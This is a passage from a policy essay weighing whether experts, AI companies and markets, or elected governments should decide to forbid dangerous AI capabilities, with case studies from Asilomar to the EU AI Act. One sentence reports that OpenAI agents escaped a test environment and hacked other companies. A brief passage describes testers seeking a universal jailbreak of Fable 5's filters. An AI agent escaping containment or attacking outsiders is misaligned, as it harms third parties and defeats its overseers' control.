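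Some of the participants also had commercial interests at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. The inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed the July letter, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech. The decision to leave out weapons looks worse now than it did then, because the Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was setting up a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to pathogens.

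Berg defended the conference in *Nature* in 2008, arguing that its openness had earned the public's trust. But he thought it had worked because most of the scientists came from publicly funded institutions, and he warned that it is too late once company scientists dominate a field, as they now do in frontier AI.

### Which AI experts?

AI experts are also much less certain about their field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year that asked when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. If it did happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by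 2065.

That spread shows how unsure a typical expert is, but experts also disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts.

These forecasts can go out of date quickly. The panel also predicted the length of software task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, and the public's was 3. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR had measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Expertise made little difference to that forecast, which fits a review Dahl cited in 1985 that found expertise seldom helped much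 with prediction. It made more difference to a longer-term forecast. Experts expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, while the public expected this by 2037. Judging by recent progress, the experts' forecast looks closer.

People who work at the AI companies expect faster change still. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed Anthropic staff and US adults for *The AI expectations gap*. They found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. According to a Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do.

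Anthropic's staff may know more than the public, since they use the best models all day and see what is being developed. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff said it had cut the time a task took to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public. But people who expect AI to change everything are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

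Murphy and colleagues report that the vast majority of forecasts from a panel of outside experts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying about imminent superintelligence. A prohibition board made up of company researchers would therefore probably see more urgent dangers than one drawn from the panel, and whoever chose the members would have a large influence on what the board decided.

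### Experts with something to gain

Americans trust independent experts more than AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, but neither group has the trust of a majority. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans at the end of 2025 and found that 43% trusted independent experts to make these decisions and 15% trusted AI companies, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*.

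During 2026 critics began to accuse company experts of playing up dangers, whereas the obvious worry is that they will play them down in order to keep building. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down, and the heads of rival companies backed him. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, replied that the companies had commercial motives for wanting to slow down. He wrote that they faced huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that customers were already punishing unpredictable models. He also accused them of wanting to form a cartel, and argued that METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff meant it was not independent. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes his reply at length.

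Sacks's argument proves less than he suggests. A company that would lose money from a cyberattack has good reason to care whether its model can carry one out, and that reason doesn't make its warning false. Sacks is an investor himself. But he has a point about rules, because a company can want a danger controlled and also want the controls to fall hardest on its competitors, and outsiders have trouble telling these motives apart. The charge against METR is more worrying for expert rule. If most people who can test frontier models come from the same small circle, the independent experts the public prefers may be hard to find.

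The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is AI's closest equivalent so far to Berg's letter. Its signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The website listed 1,171 signatories, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, gave a slightly higher figure. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. They may have had good reasons to withhold their names, but outsiders cannot check what they stood to gain or lose.

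The signatories wrote that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the means to slow down later if necessary, and did not name any capability that should not exist.

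Berg and his colleagues stopped their own experiments and asked others to do the same. The AI employees did not stop their work, explaining that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. But one company can evidently pause alone for a while. A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. A company can't stop its rivals from building the same thing, though, so the signatories turned to the government. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed but added that he would like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

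The letter is best read as testimony. Its signatories have a strong claim to be heard by governments because they have seen unreleased systems and are asking for the means to slow down work their own careers depend on. Their experience does not establish how much risk other people should accept, and they did not ask for the power to decide that.

### Experts with a public mandate

The most defensible form of expert rule is an independent agency that a legislature creates and can abolish. Viehoff rejects the claim that citizens must obey experts because they are experts. He distinguishes it from the claim that experts should fill certain offices whose authority comes from somewhere else. He doubts that experts have any right to such offices, but he sees nothing wrong with a country choosing to put them there. Citizens would then not need to work out who is best at judging an exploit. They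 would obey the agency because the law requires it, as they obey a court without checking the judge's qualifications.

Dahl's theory also leaves room for this. He distinguished delegating authority, which people can take back, from giving it up to guardians, whom they could remove only by revolution, and he objected to the latter. He thought technical experts should be governed rather than govern. An agency meets that condition if it operates under a statute, the legislature votes on its budget and courts can overrule it.

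For AI, the legislature could decide how much risk is acceptable and the agency could decide which capabilities exceed it. In the power grid example, a law might forbid any capability with more than a 1-in-200 annual chance of enabling an attack on that scale. The agency would test models, estimate the chance and publish its reasoning. It could also act within days, faster than a legislature usually can.

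Such a law would probably be much vaguer, because legislators rarely agree on a number and would be tempted to write "unreasonable risk" instead. The agency would then have to make the value judgement itself. The US Food and Drug Administration has faced this problem. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded its headquarters because its rules kept dying patients from taking risks they wanted to take. The agency knew far more about clinical trials than the patients did, but the patients knew better how the delay was harming them. Over the next few years the agency opened faster routes to approval.

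An AI agency would also have to hire from the small circle that Sacks complained about. Rules could help, such as requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies and wait before taking a job at one. The agency would need a legal right to access unreleased models. In September Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, but a company can withdraw access it has volunteered.

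Estlund's question would then have an answer, since the legislature made the agency boss and can dismiss it. But the agency's right to forbid a capability would be no better than the legislature's, and a researcher in another country would have no more say over the agency than over the legislature.

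## Should companies and their customers decide?

Where no such agency exists, AI companies decide what to build and their customers decide what to buy. Some economists and libertarians would defend that arrangement on principle, not just as a stopgap until legislators act.

### The case for the market

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, and that no central body could collect it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

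Knowledge of an AI capability's value is similarly scattered. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers for finding flaws, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, received reports of one minor flaw and four false alarms from the same model. A ministry deciding whether the capability was worth having would need to know such things about thousands of organisations, whereas a company selling the tool learns which customers find it worth the price by seeing who keeps paying.

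The market account also rests on a claim about freedom. Robert Nozick held that people may do what they like with what they own and trade with anyone willing, without further permission, as long as they violate nobody's rights. Competition also gives some protection against mistakes. If one company wrongly gives up on a useful capability, another can offer it, whereas a mistaken prohibition binds everyone. Customers can refuse to buy, which matters to companies that need revenue to train their next model.

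In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek himself accepted that prices cannot deal with damage such as factory smoke, which falls on people who never agreed to it. A translation tool does very little damage of this kind, but a tool that can hack into hospitals may do a great deal.

### Does using a product count as consent?

In an October 2026 interview, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that society should tolerate "some bad things" in return for AI's benefits and for people having agency. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replied that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. A defender of markets could answer that millions of people make the choice themselves when they use a chatbot.

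Customers do agree to some of a company's policies. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it required business customers to let it keep their traffic for 30 days to look for attacks. Businesses that objected could buy from another company, so it makes sense to say that those who stayed had consented.

But a customer can accept a risk only on their own behalf. A hospital that has never bought an AI product can still lose its records to an attacker who used one, and it cannot escape that risk by changing suppliers. In 1748, David Hume made a similar objection to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its country. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea.

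Even customers don't show, by buying a product, that they approve of everything it can do. Someone who pays for help with spreadsheets has shown that the help is worth the price, but not that the model should also be able to write exploits. Austin cites polls in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. Some of those people must use AI. Economists tend to trust purchases over polls, because people can tell a pollster they want a pause without giving anything up, but purchases don't measure whether people want a pause.

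Refusing to buy is also a weak way to stop a capability. If nine customers in ten stay away, the rest may still pay enough to keep the product going, and a single customer with bad intentions can do the damage. In effect, a market lets any one party go ahead, which was the rule most likely to let a harmful capability through.

### A harm too large to pay for

The usual economic remedy for harm to outsiders is to make the company pay for it. A company that expects to pay for all the damage it causes will build only what is worth the risk, and no official has to approve the decision.

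Suppose a company expects to make $10 billion from a capability that has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of harm to other people. The expected harm is $50 billion, so a company that had to cover all of it would drop the project. But no company can pay $5 trillion. If this one could pay at most $500 billion before going bankrupt, its expected liability would be only $5 billion. It would still expect to come out $5 billion ahead, so even a law that held it fully liable would not stop it.

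| Most the company can pay | Expected liability | Expected profit after liability |
|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion | $50 billion | −$40 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $0 |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion |

Liability does least to restrain companies with few assets. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. If large companies held back for fear of lawsuits, a start-up with little to lose could take over the work.

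The capability might still be worth building. The $10 billion is only the company's share of the benefit, and if customers gained more than $40 billion on top of what they paid, the expected benefits would exceed the expected harm. But the company has no reason to find out whether customers gain that much, because it makes money either way.

Another legal scholar, Gabriel Weil, has proposed a partial fix. When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a disaster, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk the company took. In the example, the company escapes $45 billion of expected liability. If there were a 50% chance of a smaller accident first, an extra $90 billion penalty for that accident would offset the $45 billion, and the company could afford it. The proposal works only if smaller accidents come first and courts can estimate the cost of a disaster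 that did not occur.

### What insurers can and cannot do

A government could instead require the company to insure itself for the full $5 trillion. An insurer that judged the risk correctly would charge at least $50 billion, five times the expected profit, and the company would abandon the project.

Insurance has made technology safer in the past. From 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler company insured boilers and inspected them, because it lost money when they exploded. Boilers were well suited to insurance because there were many of them, they exploded often enough for insurers to estimate the odds, and one explosion didn't set off others.

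An AI disaster has none of these advantages. The broker Aon estimates that the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital in 2024, about a seventh of what this one policy might cost. A single software flaw can also hit thousands of policyholders on the same day. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has told its insurers to exclude from standalone cyber policies any state-backed attack that cripples a country's ability to function.

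Nobody has a record for estimating the odds. An insurer that put the chance of disaster at 0.1% would charge about $5 billion, and the company would buy the policy and build. Since the company can choose its insurer, it would probably end up with the one that most underestimated the danger.

The United States ran into this problem with nuclear power. Insurers would not cover the worst reactor accidents, so in 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability. Reactor operators now share the cost of an accident up to about $16 billion, and Congress would decide what to do about any cost above that. The cap made nuclear power possible, but elected politicians decided that the public should carry the remaining risk.

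### Why companies that want to wait may still race

Competition can push companies into taking risks that none of them wants. Imagine two companies that must each decide whether to wait for safety research to catch up or race ahead. The table gives the value of each outcome to each company, with company A's value first.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

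Both companies do best if both wait. But a company that waits while its rival races gets nothing, so A's choice depends on how far it trusts B to wait. If the chance that B waits is p, waiting is worth 4p to A on average, while racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Waiting is therefore better only if p is greater than two thirds. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will wait, it will race, even though both companies would prefer that neither did.

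Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Cooperation gets harder with more hunters. If A has four rivals, each independently 90% likely to wait, the chance that all four wait is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Since a single racer is enough to make waiting fail, that chance is just too low to make waiting worthwhile for A.

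The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p on average, which for any p is more than the 4p from waiting, so A should race even if it is certain that B will wait. Trust no longer helps, but a penalty of 2 for any company that races alone would restore the stag hunt.

Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that the competition between AI companies is a stag hunt, because a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone. They say the same of the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a similar case about states racing to build superintelligence. Landemore and Tang point to how quickly Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Dario Amodei's call to slow down in September 2026. This is weak evidence for a stag hunt, because a company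 in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to slow down.

Whether companies race or hold back probably depends on how much danger they think they are in themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that each choose how fast to develop. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and once the leading firm gets ahead of it, the firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both their profits. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, they hold back without any government telling them to. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can sustain itself, as in a stag hunt. Faster progress in safety research and more patient firms both make restraint easier to sustain.

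*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with a similar turning point. In each round, two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 points each, while two who both develop safely earn 1 each, so safe development looks like the worse choice. But over the whole game, unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, and two who are always unsafe can expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of surviving. The safe players therefore do better once the risk exceeds about 13%.

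In both models the players care only about their own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would hold back more readily if they also counted the harm to society. Weak liability makes the race worse, because a company facing the $5 trillion disaster can lose no more than its own $500 billion, and so may think it worth racing on despite a danger that ought to make it hold back.

Secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them can cheat and build a longer lead before its rival notices. Landemore and Tang therefore want companies to be able to verify one another's restraint through a witness they all trust. They doubt that evaluators who are hired by the companies and use risk thresholds the companies set could reassure a rival.

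*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that companies coordinate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom, and several companies have since proposed shared limits. But an agreement between competitors not to make a product looks a lot like a cartel, and Austin reports that the companies regard antitrust law as the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety. This is awkward for defenders of the market, who rely on competition to protect customers from one company's mistakes. To agree on limits, the companies would have to suspend that competition, and somebody outside the market would have to decide whether to allow that.

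### What Anthropic decided about Mythos Preview

The best evidence that a company can restrain itself is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised them up to $100 million in free use.

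Anthropic could act before any government because it had the model first. Its warning has held up fairly well. Epoch AI, an independent research group, combined about fifteen tests and found the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. In 3 of 10 attempts, the model completed a simulated attack that no other model had finished.

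The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but those organisations were also spending much more on looking for them. One company's caution did not set the standard for the rest. OpenAI had meanwhile put GPT-5.5 on general sale, and Epoch AI placed that model two to three months ahead of the trend.

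Anthropic also intended the restriction to be temporary. It wanted to sell models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, and it released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company had previously judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

Fable 5's filters passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would defeat all the filters, and did not find one, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic released the model anyway. It acknowledged that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to develop that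 it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

The decision may have been sensible, although the government forced the model off the market three days later. But it was a judgement about how much risk other people should bear, and those people had no say in it. Customers had little say either, because they could choose whether to buy Fable 5 only after the underlying model existed and selected organisations had a version without the cyber filters. Anthropic had never proposed that the capability should not exist. Since October it has offered security professionals three levels of access to its models' hacking skills, and it decides who qualifies for each.

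Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body bringing together companies and the public sector might be the best place for large cybersecurity projects like this in the medium term.

### Constitutions written by companies

Companies also write the rules their models are supposed to follow. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024 and revises it based on experience and public feedback, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic's Claude models are meant to have and a few things they should never do. When Anthropic, its business customers and individual users want different things from Claude on a matter of safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes get the final say.

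These documents govern behaviour. A model trained not to write exploits can still have the skill to write them, so a constitution can at most ban a use of that skill. Askell and colleagues wrote their constitution for the models on general sale and acknowledge that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

Publishing the rules is valuable because outsiders can compare them with what the models do. An analysis on Lawfare, a legal affairs site, found that Claude's constitution seemed to invite more public review than the short technical instructions that many companies keep secret. But Nossel, in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, objected that it gives users no rights, no appeal and no independent review. She sits on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, so she was recommending the kind of body she belongs to. Her point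 still stands, and it applies even more to people who are not users, since a hospital worried about hacking tools, for example, has nobody to appeal to.

In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) argues that transparency is not the same as legitimacy, because publishing a document does not make its writers accountable to the people it affects. He thinks a very thorough document can even do harm, because it appears to settle questions that the public should still be debating.

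Abiri's main example is a dispute over military use. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. In response, the department labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Abiri credits Anthropic with resisting harder than any major AI company had before. But the limits it defended came from its contract, and the constitution played no part. He concludes that such decisions should not depend on one chief executive's courage.

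Abiri argues that careful thought does not give Anthropic democratic authority. This is his answer to the defence that someone must decide in the meantime and that Anthropic at least does so carefully. He also notes that Anthropic had already shown, in a 2023 experiment, that members of the public could help write such rules. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, are warier of such exercises because the company usually chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. They want outsiders to be able to organise, get independent information and challenge a company's decisions through bodies it does not control.

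The reply that someone must decide justifies some decisions better than others. Once Mythos Preview existed, somebody had to decide what to do with it, and Anthropic was entitled to restrict it because a company needs nobody's permission to hold a product back. But nobody had to build it, and a company's reason to look after a dangerous capability it already has does not give it a right to create another.

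Askell and colleagues describe Anthropic's strategy as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. They also admit that a wiser and better-coordinated civilisation would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure. In the stag hunt, a hunter makes the same bet when he stops believing that the others will wait. The bet may be correct, but each company that makes it gives the others more reason to doubt that anyone will wait.

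## Should voters and elected governments decide?

A national legislature can bind every developer in the country, which no company can do, and it can punish those that build a forbidden capability anyway. An expert agency would also get its authority from a legislature, so the standing of both depends largely on whether winning an election gives anyone the right to forbid a capability.

### Equal votes and removable rulers

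In 1945 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that people should worry less about who should rule and more about how to remove bad rulers without bloodshed. Elections let voters do this without understanding software exploits, because they only need to notice that things have gone badly and know who was in charge.

This protection is weaker against a dangerous capability, because voting a government out won't undo a pandemic that it made possible.

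Removability also doesn't explain why the losing side should obey in the meantime. The philosopher Thomas Christiano offers an explanation in *The Constitution of Equality*, summarised in his *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011). He starts from the fact that people disagree about what justice requires. Suppose 60% of voters want to forbid AI that can design viruses, 40% want to allow it, and each side thinks the other is making a serious moral mistake. A ruler who decided on the merits might choose well, but the losing side would see only somebody else's judgement overriding its own.

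Christiano holds that a society must treat its members as equals in a way that all of them can see, a principle he calls public equality. When people disagree about the right law, even the losers can recognise an equal say in making it as equal treatment. He thinks people have an interest in that say because it helps them correct other people's biases and feel at home in their society, and because it affirms their equal status. Democratic decisions have authority because they treat people publicly as equals.

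A company that secretly trained the forbidden virus model because it thought the ban foolish would therefore be counting its own judgement for more than everyone else's. *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (Viehoff, 2014) defends a similar claim, that disobeying a law in which everyone had an equal say fails to respect their equality. This answers Estlund's question about what makes somebody boss, and it does not assume that voters are wise.

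Christiano thinks equal votes are most clearly just where people have roughly equal stakes in how their society develops overall. He thinks most modern states come close, because their members share laws, schools and public services. A single decision in which people's stakes are very uneven doesn't refute this, since he counts stakes across all of a society's decisions. His argument is harder to apply to people outside the electorate, though he thinks they should have some say.

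### What a majority may take from a minority

AI can copy a person's voice from a short recording. Criminals use this to impersonate relatives on the phone, and people with motor neurone disease use it to keep speaking in their own voice after they lose the ability to talk. A majority frightened of fraud might vote to ban the capability altogether.

Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, warns against a kind of democracy that assumes the majority knows what is good in life and pushes everyone else to go along. Christiano, who shares some of this worry, argues that an elected assembly loses its authority when it knowingly violates core democratic rights or liberal rights such as freedom of conscience, expression and privacy. It also loses its authority over a persistent minority, a sizeable group that almost never gets its way in votes.

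A ban on voice copying would probably pass these tests. The patients would have lost one vote, not nearly all of them, and Christiano says that a law can be seriously unjust and still have authority. The patients would therefore have a duty to comply while they campaigned against the ban. For persistent minorities, he recommends partial autonomy or strong rights of consultation. A legislature could apply the same idea here by exempting medical use, but then the capability would still exist and the law would ban only certain uses of it.

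Ten (2011), in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, challenges Christiano on these limits. If a bad enough outcome can cancel a vote's authority, perhaps that authority depended only on outcomes. Christiano replies that something can be valuable in itself but only under certain conditions. Keeping a promise may be an example, since keeping a promise to do something seriously immoral has no such value. He adds that if a majority might mistreat a minority, giving power to an even smaller minority is an odd way to prevent it. This applies to AI because a company's board or a panel of engineers is a much smaller group than the voters.

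### Are the existing institutions enough?

Many academics and some companies want to "democratise AI" by involving more people in decisions about its design and use. Himmelreich (2022) opposes this in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, arguing that more participation duplicates what existing institutions already do and takes resources, which causes injustice. It can also create new moral blind spots, because the public overlooks things. He would instead improve the democratic quality of the agencies and executives that already make collective decisions.

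Himmelreich's first objection is the most relevant to prohibitions. He argues that people can demand democratic legitimacy from institutions that coerce them, affect their whole lives or organise their cooperation. An AI system does none of this by itself, so he thinks elected bodies should set broad rules and developers can make detailed design choices. But a prohibition does coerce people and is a very broad rule, so his test supports requiring democratic approval for it and suggests that the approval should come from a legislature.

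Some supporters of participation agree with this. *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper on participatory AI, concludes that exercises run by private bodies cannot replace democratic politics, particularly where the law will be backed by force. The remaining disagreement is over whether existing institutions work well enough. *Democratising AI* (2023) points out that using them requires few new structures, but that decisions can stall in old political disputes and don't apply outside democratic countries.

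*A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) argues that affected people should be heard even when hearing them doesn't improve the result. It cites an experiment in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining the algorithm to people did not make them think it fairer. They did think it fairer when they could discuss the division and change it, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that this may have been because people tried the alternatives and found the original division was best. The experiment also measured perceived legitimacy, and people can be wrong about whether a procedure deserves their trust. But if being heard matters in itself, voting every few years may not be enough.

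### Banning a weapon that hardly anyone had used

Elected governments have sometimes acted before a technology did much damage. In October 1995 states agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people. When the ban took effect in July 1998, the Red Cross said it was the first time since exploding bullets in 1868 that a weapon had been outlawed before reaching the battlefield, according to the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998).

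*Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reported that in 1991 a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded an American soldier looking through a rangefinder, and that the Red Cross regarded him as one of the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon. Human Rights Watch found that the United States had sent two laser systems to the same war but had not used them. No army had yet deployed blinding lasers widely.

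*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes how governments came to ban these weapons. When Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue in 1986, most governments thought the weapons were science fiction. The Red Cross held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 on whether armies could build them and what sudden blindness does to people. Sweden then pushed to add the issue to the agenda of a conference that governments had called to discuss landmines.

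In January 1995 the United States was the only country to oppose any new treaty on blinding lasers. That spring, a Chinese company advertised a portable laser that it said could injure an enemy's eyes, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May. At the end of July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary supporting a ban. He reversed the American position a month later, three weeks before the treaty conference opened.

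Elections helped here indirectly. Few Americans are likely to have based their vote on blinding lasers, but members of Congress had reason to listen to campaigners, doctors and veterans, and the Pentagon had reason to listen to Congress. Christiano thinks negotiations between governments can give people a kind of say in what other countries do, provided the governments represent their citizens and don't exploit a stronger position. The laser talks met those conditions only partly, since some of the governments taking part were unelected.

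The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) is weaker than its reputation. It forbids using or transferring the weapons, but not making them. Ten countries wanted to ban production, but four others objected that this would require inspections, which they had no time to negotiate. A member country can still legally develop and stockpile blinding lasers, so the protocol is not the kind of prohibition some people want for AI.

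The wording of the ban on blinding lasers would also be hard to copy for AI. The ban covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether as their only combat function or one of several. Negotiators chose this wording because armies already used lasers to measure distances and aim weapons, and those can blind people by accident. A similar rule for AI would miss a language model that learns to hack without anybody intending it, just as the ban leaves out laser rangefinders.

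### Europe's list of forbidden practices

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans eight practices outright. Most of the bans have conditions or exceptions, which the table simplifies.

| Banned practice | Main condition or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Only where significant harm results or is likely |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | Only where significant harm results or is likely |
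| Scoring people on their social behaviour | Only where the score leads to unrelated or disproportionate bad treatment |
| Predicting whether someone will commit a crime | Only if based solely on profiling or personality |
| Building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images | None |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Allowed for medical or safety reasons |
| Using people's bodies or faces to infer race, politics, religion or sexuality | Labelling of lawfully acquired data allowed |
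| Live identification of people in public places by police | Allowed for missing persons and trafficking victims, imminent threats to life, terrorism, and suspects in listed serious crimes |

The list was made more democratically than most rules about technology. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it then needed approval from the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and from ministers of the national governments. In June 2023 Parliament voted to ban live facial recognition completely in public places, but the governments wanted it for their police. The two sides settled on the exceptions in the table, which normally require permission from a court or an independent authority. Parliament approved the final text by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and the bans took effect in February 2025.

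Nearly all of the Act's prohibitions apply to selling an AI system or using it for a stated purpose. An employer may not use AI to read its workers' emotions, but a hospital may use the same system on patients. A laboratory may also develop a better one, because the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Military and national security uses are exempt too. The rule on face databases comes closest to a ban on building something. None of the prohibitions would have stopped Anthropic from training a model that could exploit software flaws.

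The Commission must review the list every year, but only Parliament and the national governments can change it. In May 2026 their negotiators agreed to add AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or images of child sexual abuse. This followed an outcry in January, when people used the chatbot Grok to undress others in photographs. The addition also covers companies that put a system on the market without reasonable safeguards against such images. This comes closer to regulating a capability, because it applies to general-purpose systems that nobody designed to make these images.

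The original Act took three years, and its drafters had to add rules for general-purpose models partway through because ChatGPT had arrived. The amendment was agreed about four months after the scandal. Legislators can evidently move quickly when they have a law to amend and the public can see the harm, but this means they act after the harm has happened.

### An order from an elected president

The United States acted much faster in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department answers to President Trump, who won the 2024 election, so its decision would be legitimate if being elected were enough to make a decision legitimate.

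The administration had only just settled on a different policy. In the spring Trump postponed an order setting up voluntary reporting on advanced models because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The version he issued on June 2 said it created no mandatory licensing. Heath's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) criticised even that order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* described the result as the same mandatory clearance the order had disclaimed, with less process.

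*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without the public notice and comment that new rules usually need. Nobody had previously enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend those controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover remote use.

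The letter's stated basis also didn't quite match its scope. As the Harvard Law Review essay noted, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from all countries. A legal technology company sued on June 23, a week before the department lifted the controls.

David Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness in its filters or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only when the company refused. Anthropic said the weakness was narrow, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skill. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports two rival explanations for the government's action, one involving access that Anthropic gave to a South Korean telecommunications company and the other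 involving its long dispute with the Pentagon. Voters had no good way to tell whether the government was protecting security or punishing the company.

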